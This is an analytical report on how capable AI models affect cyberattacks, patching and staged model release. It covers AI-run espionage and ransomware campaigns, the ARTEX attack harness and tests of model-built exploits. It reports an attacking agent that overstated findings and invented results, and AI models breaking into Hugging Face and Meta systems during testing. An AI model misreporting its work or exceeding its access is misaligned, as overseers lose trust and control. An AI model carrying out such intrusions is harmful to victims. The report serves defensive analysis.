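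Skilled groups already have servers, contacts and ways to move money, which a model does not supply. For them, a release mainly lowers c, while p stays high because experts can take over where the model goes wrong. If a model let the skilled attacker in the table complete an attempt for $2,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold would fall from $54,000 to $14,000, below the $18,000 threshold for the fully automated attack. On these numbers, an expert with a model could profit from smaller victims than a fully automated attacker could.

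For a beginner, p is close to zero, so almost no target is worth attacking, however little an attempt costs. A model that raises p to 0.02 changes that, but beginners are probably still more likely than experts to make a mistake that gets them caught, and less likely to know anyone who will buy stolen data. Filters on a public model should also hold back beginners more than experts, who can do some steps without its help.

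More attempts can do more harm even if the threshold doesn't change. A group with few skilled members leaves many profitable targets alone because nobody has time to attack them. Once software can carry out most of an attack, the group can attack those targets too, and pay for later attempts with the proceeds of earlier ones. This growth partly limits itself, because security companies learn to block a method they see many times, which lowers p, and a glut of stolen data lowers its price, which lowers v.

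The size of each effect depends on what attackers could already use. If a new model is neither better nor cheaper than a group's existing tools, its release leaves that group's c and p unchanged, even if the model scores high on benchmarks. The effects should also look different in records of real attacks. If skilled work became cheaper, established groups would attack smaller victims. If more beginners started attacking, the records would show unfamiliar attackers making elementary mistakes. If only volume grew, the same groups would attack the same kinds of victim more often.

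## What attackers have done with AI so far

If models have made attacks cheaper to attempt, attackers should be making more attempts, failing often and, in time, targeting smaller victims. The cases that companies and governments have described since November 2025 include a great many attempts, most of which failed. There is less evidence that attackers are targeting smaller victims.

Attacks that people carry out with AI differ from accidents in testing, such as the one in which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems. In August 2026, Meta disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models. No attacker chose the victim or made money in either case, so these accidents are little evidence of what attackers can afford.

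### Anthropic's espionage case

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including surveying the targets, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. The human operators built the system that directed the agent and stepped in at a few decision points.

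Woodward and Rogoyski call this the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale outside a laboratory. The group's other tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, so the attack was new in how much work the operators could hand to the agent. The agent also overstated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check them. An agent that does 80 to 90 per cent of the tasks may therefore cut the cost of an attack by much less than that, because the remaining tasks are the ones that need an expert.

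### ARTEX

Many of the attacks reported in the autumn of 2026 involved ARTEX, a free "harness", or software that connects a model to hacking tools and directs it through an attack. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX and why is the AI-powered hacking tool such a threat?* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the rest of the car. A Chinese security engineer published ARTEX in August on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In October he said that malicious actors had abused it and that he was not responsible for their crimes. He eventually took it down.

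On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using ARTEX against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers had also used ARTEX against banks and other financial institutions in South Korea and Japan, causing national scandals in both countries.

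The best-documented ARTEX case is the attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other organisations' computers. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government and active since 2021. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that the group used ARTEX to try to break into more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments in a cloud service), making 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed but that the group still gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations" (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). The victims included organisations in government, defence, finance and energy.

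Huntress, a second security company, checked Microsoft's account against its own data. Its paper *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes a human operator steering scripted tools, which is consistent with the use of an AI agent. This supports Microsoft's account but doesn't prove it, because attackers were running scripts long before they had agents.

ARTEX works with almost any model, including Claude and GPT, but the FBI found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, in the attacker-controlled copies it analysed. According to the FBI, attackers use these models because they are capable enough, are relatively cheap and have few visible safeguards. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but attackers do not have to run them on their own machines. Amazon found groups stealing login keys for AI services and using the stolen accounts to run models that searched for more keys. Someone else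 paid for those models, so the price hardly mattered to these groups.

Taking ARTEX off GitHub did not stop it from spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels open to the internet and first saw nine in ten of them after the removal. They counted internet addresses, so an installation that changed address could appear twice, and an open panel does not prove that anyone used it in an attack. Even so, the count suggests that withdrawing a downloadable attack tool two months after release is too late to stop its spread.

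YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that ARTEX took over a server for €2 in a laboratory test by the Dutch government's cyber security agency. The server was missing updates, so the result is weak evidence about well-maintained systems. For an attacker looking for neglected servers, however, the cost of the model has become very small compared with the risk of getting caught and the work of turning access into money.

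### Ransomware gangs

Criminals who break in for money have used agents too. In July 2026, researchers described JadePuffer, which they called the first fully agentic ransomware (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*). *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model ran the attack on cloud servers and that the encrypted data was lost. Losing the data is also bad for the criminals, because victims pay ransoms to get their files back, and fewer will pay if gangs become known for losing them.

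The later cases look more like a person working with an assistant. CloudSEK, a security company, found a server that an affiliate of the Rhysida gang had left open to the internet. An affiliate is a criminal who carries out attacks with a gang's ransomware, usually for a share of the takings. The affiliate set the targets and approved sensitive actions, and used an open-source coding agent to survey targets, prepare tools and carry work over between sessions. The server held data stolen from organisations in the United States, Europe, India, Brazil and Indonesia.

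Most of the Rhysida affiliate's attempts failed. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a search of hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw, with no confirmed success. The successful break-ins relied on leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw in Metabase, a data-analysis program. The agent let one criminal try far more targets, but people without an agent could have got in the same way.

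Other investigators describe the same division of labour. In October The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) covered affiliates who stole data and targeted an estimated 62 organisations, with people approving the AI's actions. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation for the security company Bitdefender, describes a November case in which an AI agent did some of the work and a person at a keyboard did the rest. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who directed 12 agents against targets in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

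### How well the prediction holds up

An increase in attempts by existing attackers is the best supported of the three effects a stronger public model might have. Storm-0940 and the Rhysida affiliate both tried far more targets than they broke into, which makes sense when each attempt takes little effort and most fail. Amazon reported that smaller groups can now run several campaigns at once, on a scale they could not manage before. In most of these cases people still chose the targets and approved risky steps, so human labour still limits how much one group can do.

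The evidence that AI lets beginners carry out attacks is mixed. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks, and Meyers told ABC News that "now you only need the intent to be successful". JadePuffer's lost data and the Rhysida affiliate's open server look like beginners' mistakes, though experienced criminals make mistakes too. But the affiliate worked with an established gang, and Storm-0940 had five years of practice. Thousands of open ARTEX panels suggest that it has many new and careless users, but nobody has shown how many of them have successfully attacked anyone.

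Evidence that attackers have moved to smaller victims is weaker still. Ransomware gangs attack schools, which have little money, but they did so before agents existed. The FBI's description of ARTEX is closer to what Zhuo and colleagues predicted, because the tool is good at finding systems that get little security attention, such as supplier portals and old services. But many of those systems belong to large organisations. An attacker who enters a bank through a neglected supplier portal has found an easier way to attack a rich victim.

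### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American systems failed within a week, and many people suspected an AI-driven attack. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity writer, warned of a "vulnpocalypse", a period of instability in which AI helps people find flaws far faster than vendors can fix them. But according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, she did not claim the failures were attacks, and said that what she was hearing matched the official explanation that "screwy updates" caused most of them.

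The secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on television that AI was the cause, citing an industry contact he would not name. In the same interview he said he was 98 per cent certain that the country was not seeing a cyberattack (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). The four main failures had more ordinary explanations. Evidence of a link to AI emerged for only two of them, the failures at the banks and at the National Security Agency (NSA). Senator Mark Warner's office told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that badly installed security patches had played a part in both. Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same.

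| Failure | Explanation from the operator or officials | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November, nearly 24 hours | A bug introduced in July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity | None found; Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents |
| US air traffic, 13 November, more than 9,100 cancelled flights | A flood of data destabilised old equipment while a contractor was replacing cables | None found; the investigation continues |
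| Chase and other banks, 16 November | Chase blamed a software bug; an FBI official blamed a software release that day | Patches for flaws that AI had found, according to Warner's office |
| National Security Agency's internal network | A "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance | Patches for flaws that AI had found, according to Warner's office |

A week later Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, said publicly that AI-related security patching was behind the recent banking failures (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His statement is good evidence that AI was an indirect cause of those failures, since a chief executive gains little by admitting that his own staff's repairs interrupted service. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, doubts that anyone has fully investigated the failures. But no company or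 agency has called any of them an attack, and nobody has produced evidence that AI was even an indirect cause of the Microsoft and air traffic failures. AI-driven flaw-finding did real harm at the banks, but through rushed patching rather than an attack.

### More flaws and more exploited flaws

Perlroth was right about the number of flaws. On 13 November the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). That is more than double the 48,150 that another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted in all of 2025. VulnCheck also found that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4 per cent of flaws.

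If the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at 1.4 per cent, the number exploited has roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. Everyone who runs the affected software needs to deal with each of these flaws urgently. The 2026 figure could still grow, because attackers have had little time to use flaws published in the autumn.

Other counts suggest a smaller increase. *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem* (Selden, 2026) cites Google's finding that newly exploited flaws rose by about 70 per cent, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, shows 674 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the total by mid-November would be nearer 900 than 1,400. Lichtenberg describes a separate recount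 that found little growth in the flaws that most urgently need patches, meaning those on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities or with high odds of exploitation. Exploitation has probably risen, but by less than the number of recorded flaws.

None of these catalogues includes attacks that nobody detected, and some omit attacks that others have seen. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free health-record system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks on the decoys in 23 days, using eight different flaws, none of which was on CISA's list. All of the attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so a high attack count may reflect only a few attackers.

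Attackers do not seem to favour the flaws that AI finds over other flaws. In July, VulnCheck reported that attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the flaws found by AI, and one of its researchers said that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). ARTEX appeared a month later, so the researcher's comment may already be out of date.

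### Why it is hard to blame AI

CVE entries do not record whether AI found the flaw, and records of exploitation seldom show whether AI wrote the exploit. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of this year's increase in recorded flaws, which is plausible given how well recent models find them. But Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which raises the count without making any software less safe. Programmers are also using AI to write more code, which means more flaws. IBM found a 578 per cent increase in disclosures across four major sources of software but cautioned that its data "does not establish a direct causal relationship" with AI.

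Investigators of a single attack usually see only the victim's side. The firmest evidence of AI use comes from the attacker's own machines, as with the Rhysida affiliate, or from an AI developer's records, as with the espionage case Anthropic reported. Both sources give a skewed sample, because careful criminals do not leave their servers open and developers cannot monitor open-weight models that people run privately. The public record therefore probably understates how much attackers use AI. But many published cases come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and benefit when an attack sounds new.

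Even when investigators are certain that an attacker used AI, they may not know what the same person would have done without it. Meyers says the tools have not found new types of vulnerability and do "what humans would do, faster and across a bigger set of targets". Woodward and Rogoyski likewise found that the campaigns they reviewed relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. In these cases, AI seems to have increased the speed and number of attacks more than it gave attackers new ways to break in. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know how often the same groups attacked, and how often they succeeded, before they had agents, but no public data set records this.

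Linking a rise in attacks to the release of one model is even harder. ARTEX, a free harness that made existing models easier to use, came out in August 2026. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Storm-0940's campaign also started that month. A comparison of attacks before and after Astra's release would show a sharp increase, but the attackers whose tools the FBI examined were mostly using cheap DeepSeek models. ARTEX may have mattered more to them than a stronger model.

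## Why attackers can use a new model before defenders finish patching

Attackers can use a new model as soon as they have access to it, and they need only one working exploit to start. Defenders who get the model on the same day must fix the flaws it finds and then wait for users to install the patches. Much of that work depends on people and schedules, so a better model does little to speed it up.

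### Two sequences of work

An attacker who finds one flaw too hard to exploit can move on to another. The defenders' work passes through several organisations, and users remain exposed until the last one finishes.

| Step | What a model speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds a flaw | Searching code or studying a patch | Little, if a patch shows where to look |
| Attacker builds an exploit | Most of the work | Getting past strong defences |
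| Attacker breaks in | Finding vulnerable systems | Avoiding detection, turning access into money |
| Defender finds the flaw | Searching code | Little |
| Vendor confirms the report | Reproducing the fault | Human review |
| Vendor writes the fix | A first draft | Making sure that nothing else breaks |
| Vendor tests and ships it | Automated tests | Trials on real equipment, release schedules |
| Owner installs it | Working out which machines need it | Maintenance windows, restarts, old equipment |

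Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most systems were insecure for reasons other than slow development of fixes. Vendors already met Project Zero's 90-day deadline for nearly every flaw, and many attacks succeeded long after a fix was ready. That was a fair reading of 2025, but models have since found so many flaws that reviewing and fixing them has also become a bottleneck, especially for volunteers.

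If vendors release patches sooner but owners don't install them sooner, the patch gap gets longer. In the earlier example, the vendor released its patch on day 47 and the hospital installed it on day 140. If a model let the vendor release the patch on day 15, the law firm that updates overnight would be protected from the flaw 32 days sooner. The hospital would still wait for its maintenance weekend on day 140, so its patch gap would grow from 93 days to 125. Attackers who learned of the flaw from the patch would have 32 more days to use it against the hospital.

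Some owners also have to wait for a second vendor to add the fix to its product. Murphy and Stone describe Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic. The fix was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But OpenSSL was also built into firewalls and industrial control systems, whose makers had to rebuild and test their own products first. This took weeks, and it never happened if the maker had gone out of business.

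### How a patch informs attackers

To fix its customers' software, a vendor has to send them the changed code, and attackers can get that code too. The program may have millions of lines, but comparing the old and new versions shows attackers which parts the vendor changed. They still have to work out what the change prevents and how to exploit a system that doesn't have it.

Writing an exploit used to take scarce experts a long time, which gave software owners a chance to update. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

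In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested models on N-days, which are flaws that the vendor has disclosed but some users have not yet patched. They gave the models 21 recent Windows kernel patches and the public information an attacker would have on the day of release. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in 31 minutes. Within six hours, it had crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws, at a total cost of about $2,200. A crash proves that the model has located a flaw and can trigger it, but it is not yet a working exploit.

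The model then turned eight of the flaws into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, which is the same order of magnitude as the $1,280 per exploit in OpenAI's Linux project. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight before any computer on Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, had received the patch.

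In open-source software, a fix often appears in the public code before users can install it. For the 18 Firefox patches in the same study, the median wait was 19 days. Mythos Preview built its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. An attacker with that model could have had an exploit more than two weeks before users could install the fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

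These results cover only one part of an attack. The Windows exploits, like OpenAI's Linux exploits, help only someone who already has an account on the machine, and the Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser's protections. But building exploits was the part that most depended on rare skills, so owners can no longer count on it to delay attackers for weeks.

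The study also casts doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which patches can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. It built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers could do, so an owner who postpones low-rated patches may be assuming the flaws are harder to exploit than they now are.

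A patch can also lead attackers to flaws that it does not fix. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 patch for SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software. Within days, Chinese state hackers were attacking a similar, still unpatched flaw in the same program. Programmers often repeat a mistake, and a model can learn from one patch what the mistake looks like, then search the rest of the code for it.

### How soon attackers strike after disclosure

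The most dramatic figures come from Zero Day Clock, which measures the time from a flaw's publication in the US government's vulnerability database to the earliest date in any of the clock's exploit sources. IAPS quotes averages of 2.3 years for 2018, 23 days for 2025 and 20 hours as of April 2026.

Part of this fall comes from Zero Day Clock's method, which counts only flaws with confirmed exploitation, about 1.5 per cent of the total, and groups them by the year in their CVE identifier. A flaw from 2018 that attackers first used in 2024 counts as a delay of about six years in the 2018 average. The early figures for 2026 can include only flaws that attackers exploited quickly, because a flaw from January 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 is not in the data yet.

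Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* reports that none of the exploited flaws from 2026 went more than six weeks without an exploit, compared with about 24 per cent of those from 2025. This pattern fits the explanation above, but a chart covering only the first part of a year would look much the same even if attackers had not sped up.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows a much smaller change. The median time from a flaw's CVE publication to its listing in VulnCheck's own catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, a number that stayed steady even though the number of published flaws was rising fast.

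Both sources count time from a flaw's entry in a database, which may not be when attackers first learned of it. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited nearly 30 per cent of the flaws in its 2025 data on or before the day the CVE was published. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that not all of these were zero-days. In some cases the vendor had announced the flaw before the CVE entry appeared.

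The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). High-severity flaws were exploited within three days on average, and AI appeared in only 8 per cent of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked (Townsend (2026), *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Attackers may therefore have been this fast mostly without AI, although investigators often cannot tell whether attackers used it.

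Zero Day Clock and VulnCheck both report that exploitation is getting faster, but VulnCheck's figure of 80 days is the safer estimate of how much. Rapid7's figures are more useful for deciding how quickly to patch, because they suggest that attackers take only days to start exploiting the flaws they want most.

### How long owners take to patch

Owners usually take weeks or months to fix flaws in their software. The security company Edgescan found that fixing high- and critical-severity flaws in applications and the interfaces that connect them took an average of 54.81 days in 2025 (*What the 2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report tells us*).

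The credit-rating company Moody's used data from February 2026 to study flaws disclosed over two years. Half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting were still unpatched after 87 days, compared with a median of 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Owners do prioritize exploited flaws, but they patch them only about three weeks sooner.

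Patching also seems to be getting slower. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year. That figure comes from an annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. Verizon also found that when scans detected flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of them (Sultan (2026), *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

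Many flaws that miss the first round of repairs stay unfixed for a long time. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data on 1,293 companies, in which 86 to 97 per cent of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. This does not mean that companies take more than 90 days to fix most flaws, because these percentages leave out flaws they had already fixed.

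Automatic updates are far quicker. Windows Autopatch typically offers a patch to 90 per cent of a fleet's enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. The software vendor releases patches about as quickly for an office on Autopatch as for a hospital that updates by hand, so most of the difference between 11 days and 87 comes from how owners run their machines.

### The repair backlog

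The flaws that models find are also piling up before they reach the software's owners. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that maintainers of open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had disclosed to them. It said the number was low because most of the reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

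By November the backlog was much larger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the record "a staggering failure" and noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

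The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard, updated on 2 November, counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic 2026). The German site KIberblick compared the two sources and found that the 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic (KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026)). VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. In September, it noted that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws (Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026)). By Anthropic's count, maintainers therefore patched about 208 more flaws while the ledger gained 15.

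Even so, 629 of 5,087 is only 12 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in May. The shares are not fully comparable, because the May figure covers only serious flaws and many of the later reports are new. But there is no sign that repair is catching up with discovery. Anthropic also warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, so fewer users may be protected than the number of patches suggests.

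Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment on VulnCheck's criticism when his article appeared. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had acknowledged part of the problem. The company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, and wrote that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves.

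This moves the work to maintainers without reducing it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 25 of the 34 published ones and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. One project is a small sample, and curl may have fewer serious flaws left than most. But a maintainer has to spend time on every false report before dismissing it, which leaves less time to fix real flaws.

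Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said they were faster because they did not have to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure. Project Glasswing as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders cannot follow most of the repairs because the public ledger covers only open-source projects.

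Large vendors' fixes then create work for everyone who uses their products. Microsoft released a record 1,413 fixes in October 2026 (Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). It bundles many fixes into one update, so owners do not have to install them one at a time, but they still have to test that the update does not break anything they depend on. The November bank failures showed what can happen when a large organisation installs patches badly. Each fix also gives attackers another change to study.

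### Organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, such as Google, from "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They argue that a large share of companies will not invest in defence as threats grow, or not in time, although most discussion of whether AI helps attackers or defenders assumes that they will. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

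The shortage of skilled attackers has given companies that patch late some protection, but that protection weakens as attacks become cheaper to attempt. Attackers can also build exploits faster, which leaves these companies less time to patch. Even a company that learns to patch as quickly as today's best defenders may be too slow if attackers keep getting faster. Moody's also expects smaller companies to become worthwhile targets, although there is little public evidence of this so far.

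The 2017 attack on Equifax shows why a better tool may not be enough. On 6 March, the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax's staff received a government warning, circulated it and patched within days, but they missed one old application. Attackers got in on 13 May and stayed until 30 July, taking the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax had not automated its patching or listed all its systems, although an internal audit had recommended both years earlier. A model could probably have found the forgotten application, but Equifax would first have had to connect the model to its old systems and assign someone to act on the results.

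Murphy and Stone argue that if companies wait until attacks become common before spending on security, many will be competing for the same few security specialists, and that modernising old systems takes years. They are answering the objection that waiting may be rational when a break-in costs a company less than preventing it. They add that much of the harm falls on other people. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses worldwide, while its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

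The first two replies give a company a reason to start early, but the third does not, because harm to customers and patients costs the company little unless a law or a court makes it pay. The third reply is a stronger argument for governments to set rules than for companies to change voluntarily.

### What a few weeks could change

Suppose defenders get a new model six weeks before everyone else, and vendors need two weeks to find a flaw and release a fix. That leaves 28 days to install the fix before attackers get the model. Offices with automatic updates need about 11 days. Suppose other owners patch at a steady rate, with half of them done after 87 days, the median that Moody's found. Only about 20 per cent of them will then have patched in time. Reaching 90 per cent would take about 289 days, so with the two weeks for the fix, defenders would need a head start of about ten months.

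In practice, owners do not patch at a steady rate, but the contrast does not depend on the exact numbers. Most systems that update themselves, including many personal computers, phones and browsers, can receive a patch within a few weeks. A cloud company can also repair a service it runs in that time, since customers do not have to install anything.

The head start would also help because attackers without the new model are worse at turning patches into exploits. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the public models, built two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit, even with its safeguards off. Mythos Preview built eight of each. Owners who patched during those weeks therefore faced attackers with weaker tools, as long as those attackers had no substitute for the withheld model.

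Owners who had not patched by the end of the head start would be worse off. Attackers can save every patch that vendors release during that time and study them all once they get the model. A programme that helped vendors fix hundreds of flaws would give attackers hundreds of places to look, and at about $2,000 per exploit they could afford to try many of them.

Hospitals and utilities are likely to be among these owners. In the survey of industrial operators that IAPS cites, 48 per cent named a shortage of staff or expertise as a main barrier to patching, and 47 per cent named worries about downtime. Earlier access to a model does not remove either barrier. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to organisations in power, water and healthcare, which may help them and their suppliers find flaws sooner. But a water company cannot stop its pumps whenever a patch arrives, and some of its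 equipment may be so old that the maker no longer issues patches.

For these systems, Anthropic's advice to network defenders is more useful than a short head start because it does not depend on any one patch arriving in time. Before day 140, a hospital can follow that advice by setting stricter defaults, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder.

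## How companies stage and restrict release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, but withheld the full version in case people used it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The company first released a version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November, after OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download the parameters, so OpenAI could not withdraw a version after releasing it. It also could not stop others from building a substitute. Two graduate students published their own model of the same size in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

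Anthropic and OpenAI offer their most capable models of 2026 only through an API, so they can approve users one at a time and vary what each user can do. Both companies began with small groups of defenders and added levels of access during the year.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve partners, counting itself. The other eleven were the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and nine technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

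Anthropic chose the participants, but open-source maintainers could ask for access through a separate programme. Participants could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without the source code, and stage attacks on their own systems. In return, they were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

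Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. An attempt with Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench tests cost $204 on average, so the full amount of credits would pay for about 490,000 attempts. The credits helped defenders, but they also introduced some of the world's largest software buyers to the model. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

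On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Many were in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations with wide reach, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because one repair by a large vendor can protect all of its customers. But Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations, and Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which is too many for it to choose by hand.

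### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the filtering on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security teams. It then extended access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. On 6 October the company replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

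| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it unlocks | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
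| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In the earlier example, the researcher who reported the flaw in the document-sharing software could apply for Defense Access as an individual. She would need a paid account, a passport or similar document and a description of her work, and Anthropic might ask for a live selfie. Approval would let her confirm that the flaw was real, but not develop a full attack using it. The hospital could also apply for Defense Access, but running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier.

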